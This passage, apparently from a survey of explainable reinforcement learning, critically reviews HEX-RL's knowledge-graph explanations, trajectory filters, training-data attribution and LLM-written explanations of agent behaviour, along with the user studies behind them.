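| Pentari | 70 | 44.7 | 50 | 48.2 | 60 | 56 |
| Ztuu | 100 | 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
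| Ludicorp | 150 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 | 18 | 19 |
| Deephome | 300 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temple | 35 | 7.6 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 | 8 |

Peng and colleagues convert each score to a percentage of the maximum and average the percentages. On average scores, HEX-RL reached 28.2% and Q\*BERT 30.8%. On best scores, HEX-RL was slightly ahead, with 35.8% against 34.9%. They conclude that the two agents play about equally well.

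The conclusion is reasonable, but the figures behind it look unreliable. Seven of Peng and colleagues' nine averages for Q\*BERT match the best scores in the original paper. The original averages appear in their table, but all nine are in the SHA-KG column. That column also gives Temple an average of 7.9 and a best score of 6.9, which is impossible if both describe the same runs. With the original averages, Q\*BERT completes about 26.6% and HEX-RL is ahead.

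Peng and colleagues may have retrained Q\*BERT themselves, since they report how much its results varied between runs. That could be an innocent explanation for the Q\*BERT column. A smaller problem is that the nine best scores printed for Q\*BERT average 33.0% rather than 34.9%. HEX-RL's average best score also falls to 33.9% without the reward for new facts. None of this suggests that explainability reduced HEX-RL's performance much, but a difference of two or three percentage points in this table isn't good evidence that either agent is better.

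Peng and colleagues note that the strongest trained agents for text games at the time mostly used recurrent networks because transformers did worse. HEX-RL's best score in Zork was 40, which is what an agent would get for entering the kitchen (10 points), reaching the cellar (25) and taking the egg (5), and nothing else. The explanations therefore come from an agent that does not get far into most of its games.

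The reward for new facts also gives the agent reasons that the templates can't express. The agent might open a bottle or walk into an unfamiliar room mainly because doing so adds triples to its graph. A faithful explanation would then be "I open the bottle because I may learn something new", but HEX-RL can only cite facts already in the graph.

### Where the explanations fail

Peng and colleagues print some examples in which they think HEX-RL's explanation is better than one from attention over the game text, and others in which they think HEX-RL failed. The explanations from text attention are excerpts from what the agent had just read.

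| Place and command | Explanation from text attention | Explanation from graph attention | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork, kitchen: "open bottle" | "On the table is an elongated brown sack, smelling of hot peppers." | "I am in the Kitchen now. I have bottle. Bottle is interactable." | Graph better |
| Zork, up a tree: "take egg" | "In the birds nest is a large egg encrusted with precious jewels." | "egg is interactable." | Graph better |
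| Library, rare books room: "use key" | "The shelves are nearly bare." | "I have key. key is interactable." | Graph better |
| Zork, forest path: "go up" | "This is a path winding through a dimly lit forest." | "tree is interactable." | Graph failed |
| Library, rare books room: "go west" | "The door out is to the north." | "I am in the Rare Books now." | Graph failed |
| Balances, grasslands: "go north" | "You are carrying a cedarwood box." | "I am in the near Hut now." | Graph failed |

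The successes are less convincing on a second look. In the kitchen example, the bottle is sitting on the table, so "I have bottle" appears to be false. In the egg example, the text excerpt mentions precious jewels, which is arguably a better reason than the one from the graph.

The failure on the forest path is more revealing, because Peng and colleagues open their paper with almost the same explanation. In their opening figure, the agent climbs the tree, and the immediate explanation is "I am in the Forest Path now" and "trees are interactable". This looks more sensible there because a second explanation adds that the agent climbs to take the egg. That purpose comes from analysing whole runs, not from the attention weights.

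Peng and colleagues trace the failures to errors in the graph and to reasons that the graph doesn't store. Movement is an example of the second. The text in the grasslands mentions a faint path to the north, which would explain going north. But if HEX-RL follows Q\*BERT's rules, the graph records a connection between two places only after the agent has walked it. On a first visit, the graph might contain "path" as an object but not where the path leads. Exploring new places is a large part of these games, so the explanations would be weakest where listeners often need them.

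Going west in the rare books room, by contrast, was probably a mistake, because the only exit in the description is to the north. No fact about the room would make the command sensible. A useful explanation would help the listener notice this. "The door out is to the north" does so by accident, but "I am in the Rare Books now" does not.

### The study of 40 people

Peng and colleagues then asked people which kind of explanation they preferred. They recruited 40 participants online, most of whom didn't know the games. Each participant first read a description of a game, answered questions about it and played a short demonstration.

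The researchers had prepared 60 pairs of explanations from Zork, Library and Balances. In each pair, one explanation came from hierarchical graph attention and the other was the excerpt of game text with the most attention. Each participant saw ten random pairs and answered three questions about each:

- Which explanation makes you more confident that the agent made the right choice?
- Which expresses more human-like thinking?
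- Which makes you understand why the agent made the choice?

At least five people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted. Participants favoured the graph explanations on all three questions, by statistically significant margins. Agreement between participants was only fair by the usual standard.

The text explanations did slightly better on human-likeness than on the other two questions. People who preferred them found them intuitive and called the graph explanations robotic, while those who preferred the graph explanations complained that the excerpts were incoherent. Both complaints make sense, since an excerpt such as "The shelves are nearly bare" is good English but has no obvious connection with using a key.

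Participants' answers to the three questions were closely related. The correlation was 0.89 between human-likeness and understanding, and 0.70 and 0.67 for the other two pairs. Participants may have been answering from a general impression, in which case the three wins are largely the same result.

The bigger weakness is that the two kinds of explanation differ in source and form as well as in attention weights. One kind consists of short facts about named objects, and the other consists of excerpts from written descriptions of a scene. People might prefer the short facts regardless of how the program chose them.

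A simple rule that prints a fact about the object named in the command could probably produce many of the same sentences without attention. For "open bottle", "take egg" and "use key", it could find the same facts that HEX-RL cited. A fairer baseline would have used the same graph and templates, but chosen the facts by this rule or at random. If people still preferred HEX-RL's choices, attention would be part of the reason.

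Even that study would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The question about confidence is a particular problem, because an explanation that makes people confident in a bad move would score higher.

### Testing the cited facts

Peng and colleagues describe their attention mechanism as pointing to the facts "that most influenced the choice of actions". Testing this claim would require removing the cited triple and measuring the change in the command's probability. They report no such perturbation test. HEX-RL should be easier to test this way than an agent that sees pictures, because a tester can delete a single fact without introducing anything like the black patch left by masking part of an image.

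The graph mask lets HEX-RL name only objects that are in its graph, so deleting every fact about the egg would make "take egg" impossible, whatever the network had attended to. Any explanation that mentioned the egg would then pass the test. The tester should remove the fact only from what the network encodes and leave the egg available to the mask.

The test result can also depend on which of the three routes to the policy the tester blocks. Suppose the probability of "take egg" hardly changes when the tester removes "egg is interactable" from the attribute sub-graph alone, but falls sharply when the tester also removes it from the encoding of the whole graph. The fact in the explanation would have mattered, but the network would have used it through a route that the attention weights don't measure. Those weights would then have been poor evidence for a correct explanation, and might well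 pick out the wrong fact at the next step.

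## HEX-RL's explanations of whole trajectories (2021–2022)

HEX-RL's attention-based explanations cite only facts from the current step, so they can't explain why the agent picks up a lamp that it will only need later. Peng and colleagues added a second method to explain such actions. After training, they save 300 runs of the agent, with the game's text, each command, the knowledge graph, the score, the critic value and the immediate explanation. A program then searches the runs for later steps that explain an earlier command.

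People often explain agents this way without being asked to. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Most of the explanations mentioned a later action that depended on the current one. One person wrote that attacking requires an army, which you get by training marines. The paper calls this pattern an *opportunity chain*, in which "A enables B and B causes C", and Zork's lantern is another example of it.

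### Counting which steps occur together

To explain a command A, HEX-RL considers the steps that follow it. For each later step B, it estimates

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × C(A) / C(B),

where C(A) and C(B) are the numbers of times the two steps occur in the saved runs. If each step happens at most once per run, this is simply the share of the runs containing B that also contain A. Peng and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that B requires A. They keep B as a possible reason for A if the value is above 0.5, and they work backwards from the goal to build a chain of such steps. They call this the Bayesian state filter.

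In the HEX-RL paper's example, the agent takes the egg because it will open the egg. I have invented counts to show how the filter works. Suppose the agent takes the egg (A) in 240 of the 300 runs and opens it (B) in 120 of those. Then P(B | A) is 120/240, or 0.5, and P(A | B) is 0.5 × 240/120 = 1. The agent took the egg first in every run where it opened the egg, so "open egg" passes the filter.

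Suppose the agent also opens the mailbox at the start of all 300 runs. It therefore opens the mailbox in all 120 runs in which it opens the egg, so this pair also scores 1. The filter would accept "I open the mailbox because I will open the egg".

Finally, suppose that the agent opens the kitchen window in every run but reaches it by three different routes, each used in 100 runs. Any step that belongs to only one route scores 100/300, or 0.33, and the filter drops it, so the explanation contains nothing about how the agent reached the window.

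| Earlier step (A) | Later step (B) | Runs with B | Runs with both | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take egg | Open egg | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | Kept, correctly |
| Open mailbox | Open egg | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | Kept, wrongly |
| Follow one of three routes | Open window | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | Dropped |

### Why co-occurrence isn't dependence

The mailbox gets a perfect score because the agent opens it whatever else happens. One possible correction is to subtract how often A occurs in all runs. The agent takes the egg in 80% of all runs and in 100% of the runs where it opens the egg, a difference of 20 percentage points, while the difference for the mailbox is zero.

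But this correction would also remove some real dependencies. If the agent takes the lantern in all 300 runs and lights it in 290, the difference is again zero, even though the agent can't light the lantern without having it. The counts for the lantern look just like those for the mailbox. More runs wouldn't help, as with the rug that the agent moves before taking the lantern.

Telling the two cases apart requires changing what the agent does. In a text game, a researcher can do this fairly easily by restoring a saved position from before the agent took the lantern, skipping that command, and checking whether lighting the lantern still works later. Jericho, the collection of games that HEX-RL plays, already includes the necessary tools. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Jericho identifies which commands would work in a given position by trying them in the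 game's simulator and restoring the position afterwards. Peng and colleagues say they learn a "graphical causal model", but they describe only counts from runs in which nobody intervened.

The scores also depend on what counts as the same step. Peng and colleagues define a step as an observation, a command and a knowledge graph, but don't say how closely two steps must match. The graph accumulates facts during a run, so it might differ between two visits to the same tree. If the program required exact matches, it would split one common step into many rare ones. A step B that occurred in only one run would then give every earlier step in that run a score of 1. This may partly explain why the filter was more accurate with more runs in the researchers' early experiments.

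The three-route problem occurs in Peng and colleagues' results. In one run of Zork, the goal is to open the window behind the house. The agent wanders through the forest and around the house first, and the filter cuts its eight commands to a single step, "open window" behind the house. Peng and colleagues say that the player must first get to the north side of the house, and that there are too many ways of getting there for the filter to find the essential steps. They suggest that explanations get worse as a game offers more branching paths. One published failure is weak evidence for a general rule, but the arithmetic supports it. If two routes are equally common, each scores exactly 0.5, which is already too low to pass the filter.

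Their diagnosis seems slightly wrong, though. In the printed run, the agent first reaches the window from a clearing to the east, without passing the north side of the house, so the filter correctly did not present the north side as essential. All the routes end behind the house. A program that counted arrivals there, rather than the steps of each route, would find one in each of the 300 invented runs. Saulières and colleagues' method for explaining an outcome works more like this, because it looks for the condition that an earlier action made possible.

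### What the language model filter removes

The second filter uses CALM (Contextual Action Language Model), which Yao and colleagues built to suggest commands to agents that play text games. They started with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 426 transcripts of people playing 590 games. CALM predicts the next command from the previous text, the previous command and the current text.

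HEX-RL instead gives CALM the text at step A, the command at A and the text at step B. If the command at B is among CALM's top 20 suggestions, B stays in the explanation. Peng and colleagues hoped this would select steps a human player would likely take and so make the explanations more natural.

The filter should be good at removing an agent's strange habits. Yao and colleagues mention "throw egg at sword" as a command that the game accepts but people never type. If a trained agent did this in every run, it would be a good reason for taking the egg according to the counts. CALM probably wouldn't generate the command, so the filter would remove the step.

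It is less clear that CALM can remove the mailbox error. A player holding a closed egg might well open it, whether or not they opened a mailbox earlier, so CALM can suggest "open egg" from the text at B alone. HEX-RL checks only whether the command is on CALM's list. To test for a connection, it would have to compare the probability CALM assigns to the command with and without the information about A.

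CALM was also designed for consecutive steps. When the agent takes the lantern in the living room and lights it four steps later, the filter gives CALM the living room followed directly by the dark cellar, a sequence that would never occur in a transcript. CALM might still suggest the lantern, since darkness is a strong hint.

A few common commands, such as "north", "take all" and "examine", make up a large part of the transcripts, so steps that use them will pass easily, but steps that use unusual commands are less likely to pass. When Yao and colleagues tested CALM along winning runs of 28 games, its top 15 suggestions included only around 30% of the commands that would have worked. Many of the missing commands were probably useless, but a puzzle's solution can also be a command that players rarely type.

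### What the semantic filter removes

The third filter keeps a step B if it meets at least one of four conditions:

1. The commands at A and B name the same thing, as in "take egg" and "open egg".
2. The knowledge graphs at A and B share an entity, such as the lamp.
3. A and B happen in the same place, or A takes the player to the place where B happens.
4. The step has a non-zero reward or a critic value that is far from zero.

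The first condition is the best fix for the mailbox error, because "open mailbox" and "open egg" share no object. It also works well when related actions are many steps apart, since "take lamp" and "turn on lamp" still share the lamp.

The other conditions can reintroduce errors. Taken literally, the second condition would accept almost anything, because a full knowledge graph contains everything the agent has learned so far, including a node for the player. Peng and colleagues give the example of a lamp that appears in both *observations*, so the program may be comparing only what is visible at each step.

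The fourth condition doesn't require any link to A, so taking the egg would qualify as a reason for opening the mailbox because it earns 5 points. The critic value also barely reflects early preparation, such as picking up a lamp that the agent will need forty steps later. HEX-RL uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 25 points adds about 8.7 to the critic value from ten steps away but only about 0.4 from forty.

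The two later filters can only remove steps, so they cannot correct the three-route error, in which the first filter drops all the routes to the window.

### The explanations that come out

The finished explanation is a shortened transcript containing the selected steps. Peng and colleagues print four examples:

| Game and goal | Commands in the full run | Commands in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
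| Zork: take the egg | 5 | "up", "take egg" |
| Library: take the book | 6 | "undo door", "south", "take all" |
| Balances: examine the pile | 11 | "examine book", "examine furniture", "examine pile" |
| Zork: open the window | 8 | "open window" |

They present the first three as successes. The egg explanation gives a sensible reason for climbing the tree, which the immediate explanation ("tree is interactable") does not.

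The explanation from Library leaves out a pointless detour into a computer room. But it also leaves out the run's first command, "undo door with key", which unlocks the rare books room and is the kind of early step a trajectory-level explanation is supposed to find. The explanation starts with a door that is "unlocked but shut" and doesn't say how it was unlocked.

In Balances, the goal is to examine a pile of oats in a valley. The explanation includes searching some broken furniture, which turns up a box and earns 5 points, but nothing in the transcript suggests that the player needs the box to look at the oats. It leaves out the two moves that take the player to the valley. The filter's fourth condition could explain both the inclusion and the omission, since the furniture earned a reward and the moves didn't. The explanation also doesn't match the full run it condenses, in which examining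 the furniture reveals "nothing special" and no box or points are mentioned.

Three of the four explanations are the last one, two or three commands of the run. A program that always printed the end of a run would have produced the same three explanations without counting anything. The exception is the explanation from Balances, which contains the most doubtful choice of steps.

### How people rated them

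In the first of three studies, Peng and colleagues compared these explanations with the step-by-step ones. Participants read a whole run and its goal, then used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much they agreed with five statements:

- They could get the same score as the agent by following the explanation.
- The explanation looked as if a human had made it.
- It was easy to understand.
- They understood why the agent took this sequence of actions, given the goal.
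- It was easy to read.

At least five people rated each explanation. The trajectory-level explanations scored significantly higher on the fourth statement and about the same on the others. Most participants said the condensed version made the agent's goals easier to understand than an explanation of every step did.

This result is believable and concerns the quality the method was meant to improve. But the trajectory-level explanations were much shorter, so people may have found the goal easier to follow because they had less to read. Comparing them with the last few steps of each run, or with a random selection of the same length, would have shown whether the filters helped. The first statement could have been tested directly by giving people the explanation and letting them play. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to such a test. In its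 study, 90 people predicted what an agent would do next, a task with right answers, and its explanations did better than two alternatives.

The other two studies tested the later filters. In them, 30 participants compared pairs of explanations, using the same three questions as in the study of immediate explanations. One study added CALM to the first filter, and the other added the semantic filter to those two filters.

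| Question | Effect of adding CALM | Effect of adding the semantic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Significantly preferred | Significantly preferred |
| Human-likeness | No significant preference | Significantly preferred |
| Understanding | Significantly preferred | Significantly preferred |

CALM made no significant difference to human-likeness. This is a little surprising, because Peng and colleagues chose a model trained on human play partly to make the explanations more natural. Answers to the three questions were again closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.90.

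Peng and colleagues conclude that all three filters are necessary. The studies suggest that each later filter improves the explanations when added in this order. But nobody saw explanations from the semantic filter without CALM, or from the later filters without the counts. The semantic filter might account for most of the improvement by itself, since it is the best suited to removing unrelated steps.

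### Whether the agent acted for that reason

A trajectory-level explanation can be read as a claim about the game or about the agent. For example, "I take the egg because I will open it" can mean that opening the egg requires taking it, or that the agent took the egg in order to open it.

The counts in the egg example suggest that the first claim is true and the second is doubtful. In half of the runs in which the agent takes the egg, it never opens it. Taking the egg also earns 5 points immediately, which would be enough reason for an agent trained to collect points to take it. The program's score, P(A | B), measures how often the earlier step accompanies the later one. Even the reverse, P(B | A), would show only how often the agent opens the egg after taking it, and opening it could still be a side effect of having it.

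The two claims need different tests. One could test the claim about the game by skipping the command and checking whether the later step still works, and the claim about the agent by removing the supposed benefit and retraining. If an agent trained in a version of Zork with no way to open the egg still takes the egg just as often, then opening it wasn't the original agent's reason for taking it.

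Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that an agent's reasons can't in general be recovered from its value estimates, because many different expected futures can produce the same value. Their example is a game with two choices in a row. Going up twice or down twice earns 2 points, and the mixed routes earn 1. An agent that has learned this gives the starting state a value of 2 whether it expects to go up or down.

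They get around this by recording the expected future during training. Alongside each Q-value, the agent learns a *belief map* H, which holds a number for every state and action that might follow. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)].

Here α is again the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. The term 1_{s,a} is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the same as for Q-values, except that it adds up expected visits instead of rewards. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding up the results therefore gives the Q-value.

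Suppose that γ is 0.9 and an agent expects to take the egg, climb down the tree and open the egg. The map for taking the egg would have entries of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for these steps. If the only reward is 5 points for taking the egg, the Q-value is 1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 5. The agent expects to open the egg, but this adds nothing to the value of taking it, so "I take the egg because it earns points" would be a better explanation than one that cites opening it.

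An agent's belief map can also reveal reasons that no record of actual play would contain. Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of blackjack hands. Its belief map exaggerated the chance of going over 21, so it stopped taking cards too early. Saved runs such as HEX-RL's contain what happened after each action, which may differ from what the agent expected.

The belief map has to be built during training, so it can't be added to an existing agent. The proof that it matches the Q-values covers only agents that store their values in a table and start both the map and the Q-values at zero. Yau and colleagues report that the map also works well with neural networks, but without that guarantee. Even an exact map explains the value of an action rather than the computation inside the network.

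### Tracing a decision to the runs that taught it

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) instead explains a decision by looking for the training runs that taught the agent to make it. In the lantern example, HEX-RL would point to the cellar later in the same run, while this method might point to earlier runs in which a player without a lantern was eaten. The second explanation is arguably closer to the cause, since only past runs can have shaped the agent's choice.

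The method is for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs. Retraining without each run in turn would take too long, so Deshmukh and colleagues group similar runs first:

1. A neural network turns each run into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups runs with similar numbers.
3. For each group, the researchers remove its runs from the data and train a new agent from scratch in the same way as the original.
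4. In the state to be explained, they compare each new agent's action with the original's and keep the groups whose removal changed the action most.
5. If several groups remain, they choose the one whose removal changed the overall dataset least.

The result is a set of training runs, so people have to describe in words what the runs have in common, for example "falling into the lava".

The main demonstration uses a 7 × 7 grid in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava. The researchers sorted 60 training runs into ten groups. In one cell near a corner, the agent goes right, and the method attributes this to a group that includes runs that never pass through the cell. This is useful because an explanation based only on the current state could not include those runs. Across the grid, removing a single group changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of states, and only three groups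 were ever responsible for a decision.

The results for Seaquest, the submarine game, are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight groups changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states. The groups can hardly all be that important, so much of the change probably comes from retraining on slightly different data. A control that removed the same number of runs at random would have helped separate the effect of retraining from the effect of removing a particular group.

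Because so many actions change, the fifth step may determine most of the attributions. The groups that received the most attributions were almost exactly those whose removal changed the dataset least. The size of that change is the same for every state, so an attribution based mainly on it explains little about a particular decision.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report that the agent trained on all the data had an estimated return at least as high as the others' in all three test environments. Their figures support this for the grid, but in Seaquest, two of the eight agents trained on less data had higher estimates, as did three of the ten in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

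Ten people who understood the grid then picked the run that best explained an action. In 70% of cases, they chose a run that the method had also selected. Since two of the four options came from the method, guessing would have given 50%. The study tests whether people's intuitions agree with the method, and Deshmukh and colleagues take the disagreements as a sign that people overlook what influenced the agent.

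In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. They had the original code only for the grid and wrote the rest themselves. On the grid, they confirmed that distant runs can matter. When they removed the runs to which the choice to go right had been attributed, the retrained agent no longer preferred any direction in that cell. On a larger grid, most of the decisions they examined were attributed to runs that were, on average, more than six steps away.

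They had less success in Seaquest, where they could match only one of the three behaviours that the original paper had identified in the groups. Removing a group changed the action in at most 37.5% of cases, compared with over 90% in the original. They had less computing power and perhaps a different version of the game, so the original figures aren't necessarily wrong. But the attributions depend on how retraining changes the agent's actions, which seems to vary a lot with the details of training. They repeated the human study with 20 people and got a similar result (72.5%), but considered the sample too small to be conclusive. They object that the method attributes each decision to only one group, when several might have contributed.

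Whole runs may be too coarse a unit for explaining an action. A run through Zork includes climbing a tree, opening a window and exploring a cellar, and the agent may have learned to take the lantern only from the cellar part. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore divide runs into segments that each contain one kind of behaviour, and attribute actions to those segments.

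HEX-RL's behaviour is also hard to attribute to particular training data because the agent produces that data by playing. If a researcher deleted an early run and restarted training from there, the agent would play differently, which would change all the later runs. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends attribution to this kind of training.

Such methods need careful controls. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then checked whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by how much each one changed the model's parameters, without considering the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method designed to find the cause.

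## Language models that write explanations from trajectories (2023–2026)

Deshmukh and colleagues' method produces a group of training runs, and people must then describe what the runs have in common. A general-purpose language model can write such descriptions. Earlier programs mostly filled in templates, as HEX-RL does, or used a network trained on human explanations of one game. A researcher can give a model such as GPT-4 a written record of what an agent saw and did, ask why it acted that way, and get a fluent answer without further training.

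The fluency brings a new risk, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any action, whether or not the record supports it. A template can contain only what the program puts into its slots. Researchers call false statements presented as fact *hallucinations*. How much the model has to fill in depends largely on its input.

### A path through a decision tree

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, give GPT-4 a simplified copy of the agent's policy. Their agents search a simulated building of 4 × 5 rooms, any of which can contain rubble, a victim or both. An engineer can clear rubble, and a medic can heal victims. The method has three steps:

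1. Record many runs and train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to choose the same actions as the agent.
2. In the state to be explained, follow the tree to its decision and write down the tests along the way. This list is the *decision path*.
3. Give GPT-4 the path and the action, along with a description of the task, a note on what the path means and some example explanations.

Suppose the medic heals a victim, and the path shows that the room has a victim and no rubble. GPT-4 might then write, "The medic heals the victim because there is a victim in the room and no rubble in the way." Both reasons come from the path, so the model has little to make up.

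These explanations describe the tree's decisions, though, and the agent's network may make its decisions differently. If the engineer always clears a room before the medic heals anyone there, the network could be responding to the engineer's earlier visit while the tree tests for rubble, and both would choose the same actions in the recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the path contains rules the agent "may have reasoned with".

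To check for hallucinations, they examined 30 explanations, ten each for a good policy, a poor policy and a policy that always goes north. They compared these with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from five randomly chosen states and actions, and with explanations it wrote without any evidence of the agent's behaviour. The decision paths led to significantly fewer hallucinations than either alternative.

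The policy that always goes north is a particularly good test because any reason that cites rubble or victims must be false. For this policy, GPT-4 made more factual errors with the five examples than with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that its claims were more cautious and less useful without evidence. A low hallucination count can therefore mean that an explanation contains very little information.

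In a study of usefulness, 32 people each judged explanations of ten actions. They significantly preferred GPT-4's explanations to sentences that a template produced from the same decision paths. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to GPT-4's.

GPT-4 and the template started from the same evidence, but GPT-4 tended to mention the same features as the human expert, while the template often mentioned ones such as "not in room", which Zhang and colleagues consider less helpful. If the tree relied on someone's absence from a room, though, leaving that out makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful to the tree. GPT-4 was selecting evidence as well as rewording it, and selections that seemed sensible to people did better in the study.

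Five people also asked GPT-4 follow-up questions. They mostly found this unhelpful when the agent behaved as they expected, but helpful when it followed a poor policy of exploring every room before rescuing anyone. These 20 responses are not much evidence, but templates can't easily offer that kind of conversation.

Two later versions, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), keep the same three steps. The 2025 version assumes that the explainer has no information about what the agent was rewarded for, so the language model infers any purpose it mentions, such as saving victims quickly, from the task description and the agent's behaviour.

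### Captions of fifty episodes

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) asks a language model to summarise a whole policy, whereas a decision path explains one action. The agents move through small grid worlds, for example to find a key and unlock a door. A program with fixed rules turns each observation into a sentence about the objects in view and each action into a phrase such as "turn left". After 50 episodes, GPT-4 Turbo is given these captions, the running reward totals and a description of the task, and asked to summarise the policy.

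One agent could see only a 3 × 3 area. From its captions, the model inferred that the agent follows a "right-wall method", moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. No single caption contains this pattern, so the model had to find it by comparing many steps. For another agent, which acted at random, the model described the behaviour as unstructured and noted that the agent picked up keys and dropped them without using them. This is encouraging because it shows that the model does not always invent a strategy.

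The wording still varies between attempts. Admoni and colleagues generated ten summaries of each agent, converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the lists. They kept the summary fifth closest to the average, as a compromise between general statements and specific details. This procedure controls how typical a summary is but doesn't check whether it is true.

The researchers recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. For each agent, three of the students watched videos of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries, including the model's, into separate points and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. By this measure, the model's summaries covered 81.4% of the students' points. The students also judged the correctness of points they hadn't made themselves, and the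 model's points scored 81.9%.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that there were few hallucinations. That seems a little generous, since the summaries lost almost a fifth of the available marks. However, a student who had seen only two minutes of video might also reject a true statement about 50 episodes. Unfortunately, the evaluation did not include the random agent, for which any strategy described in the summary would have been a clear error.

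The paper's example of a likely hallucination is "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." None of the students accepted it. Walls may have appeared often in the captions because they were in view, and the model could have turned this into a habit of checking for them. The log contains what the agent could see and what it did, but not what it checked. Other claims are easier to test. For example, the model estimated that one agent takes 15 to 25 steps to finish, and the average over 500 episodes was 20.25.

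The user study compared the text with video summaries by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the algorithm that Huber and colleagues used to select important moments. After exclusions, 192 participants remained. They watched an agent for two minutes and then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on every measure, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

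In a second task, which had right answers, participants received either text or video summaries of the agents and, for each summary, had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

People strongly preferred the text, but it didn't measurably help them recognise the agent. Some of their comments suggest why they liked it. One participant had seen the agent turn at odd moments in the video and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the agent's code or network, so these readers mistook a description of the agent's behaviour for an explanation of what caused it.

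### Predicted rewards

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, gives the language model something from inside the agent. Towers's *temporal reward decomposition* retrains the agent to predict the reward at each future step separately, instead of a single Q-value:

q(s, a) = (E[R₀], γE[R₁], γ²E[R₂], …, the discounted total of everything later).

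Here E[Rᵢ] is the reward the agent expects i steps from now, and the entries add up to the Q-value. In one small example, the agent can go up or down. The first two entries each cover two steps, and the lists are (0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) for down. The Q-values are similar, 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, but the agent expects some reward almost at once if it goes down and none until later if it goes up.

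The agent learns the list one entry at a time. It compares the first entry with the reward it receives. It compares each later entry with γ times the preceding entry in the next state's list, because a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. Towers retrained agents that had already learned to play Atari games, and the retrained agents scored nearly as well as the originals. The lists describe the retrained agent, so using them to explain the original assumes that both agents predict the same rewards.

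GPT-4o then turns the next 40 predictions into a sentence. In one Breakout scene, the predictions peak at 1.03 about three or four steps ahead. When the prompt had no information about the game, GPT-4o wrote of a significant positive reward "around 4 timesteps". When the prompt included the rule that breaking a brick earns 1 point, it wrote that the agent would break a brick in 3. The second sentence is much easier to understand, but the brick came from the prompt, since the agent's predictions contain only reward amounts and times.

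Some of the other printed examples contain clear mistakes. In another Breakout scene, the highest predicted reward is only 0.27. The prompt explained that, because each brick is worth 1 point, this means roughly a 27% chance of breaking one at that step, but GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick, "with a high level of confidence". In a Space Invaders scene, GPT-4o placed the same peak two, three and one steps ahead under three versions of the prompt. Prediction lists are good evidence of what an agent expects, but a language model can misreport them. A program that located the peak and copied its height into the sentence would avoid both errors.

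Towers tested the sentences by asking 100 people to work out an agent's goal. He trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a scene and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal |
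|---|---|
| Videos of the agent's decisions in similar past states | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o's summary of predicted rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's preferred action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

This is an unusually good test of whether people learn the agent's purpose, because the researcher chose it and so knows the right answer. The language model's summaries helped somewhat, but the videos helped much more. In principle, the timing of the rewards is almost enough to identify the goal. The agent that eats dots gets a point every two or three steps, the one that seeks energy pills and ghosts gets one every 20 to 30, and the last two gain or lose half a point at every step. Most participants couldn't infer the goal from a sentence. Their confidence was also only weakly related to their accuracy.

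### Language models that choose the evidence

Someone who wants an explanation may not know whether to ask for saliency, predicted rewards or a simulation. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Kim and colleagues who built the driving explainer), a language model makes that choice. The system divides the work among five language-model agents. A coordinator chooses a tool, a coder writes any program the question requires, an evaluator and a debugger check and repair the code, and an explainer puts the result into words.

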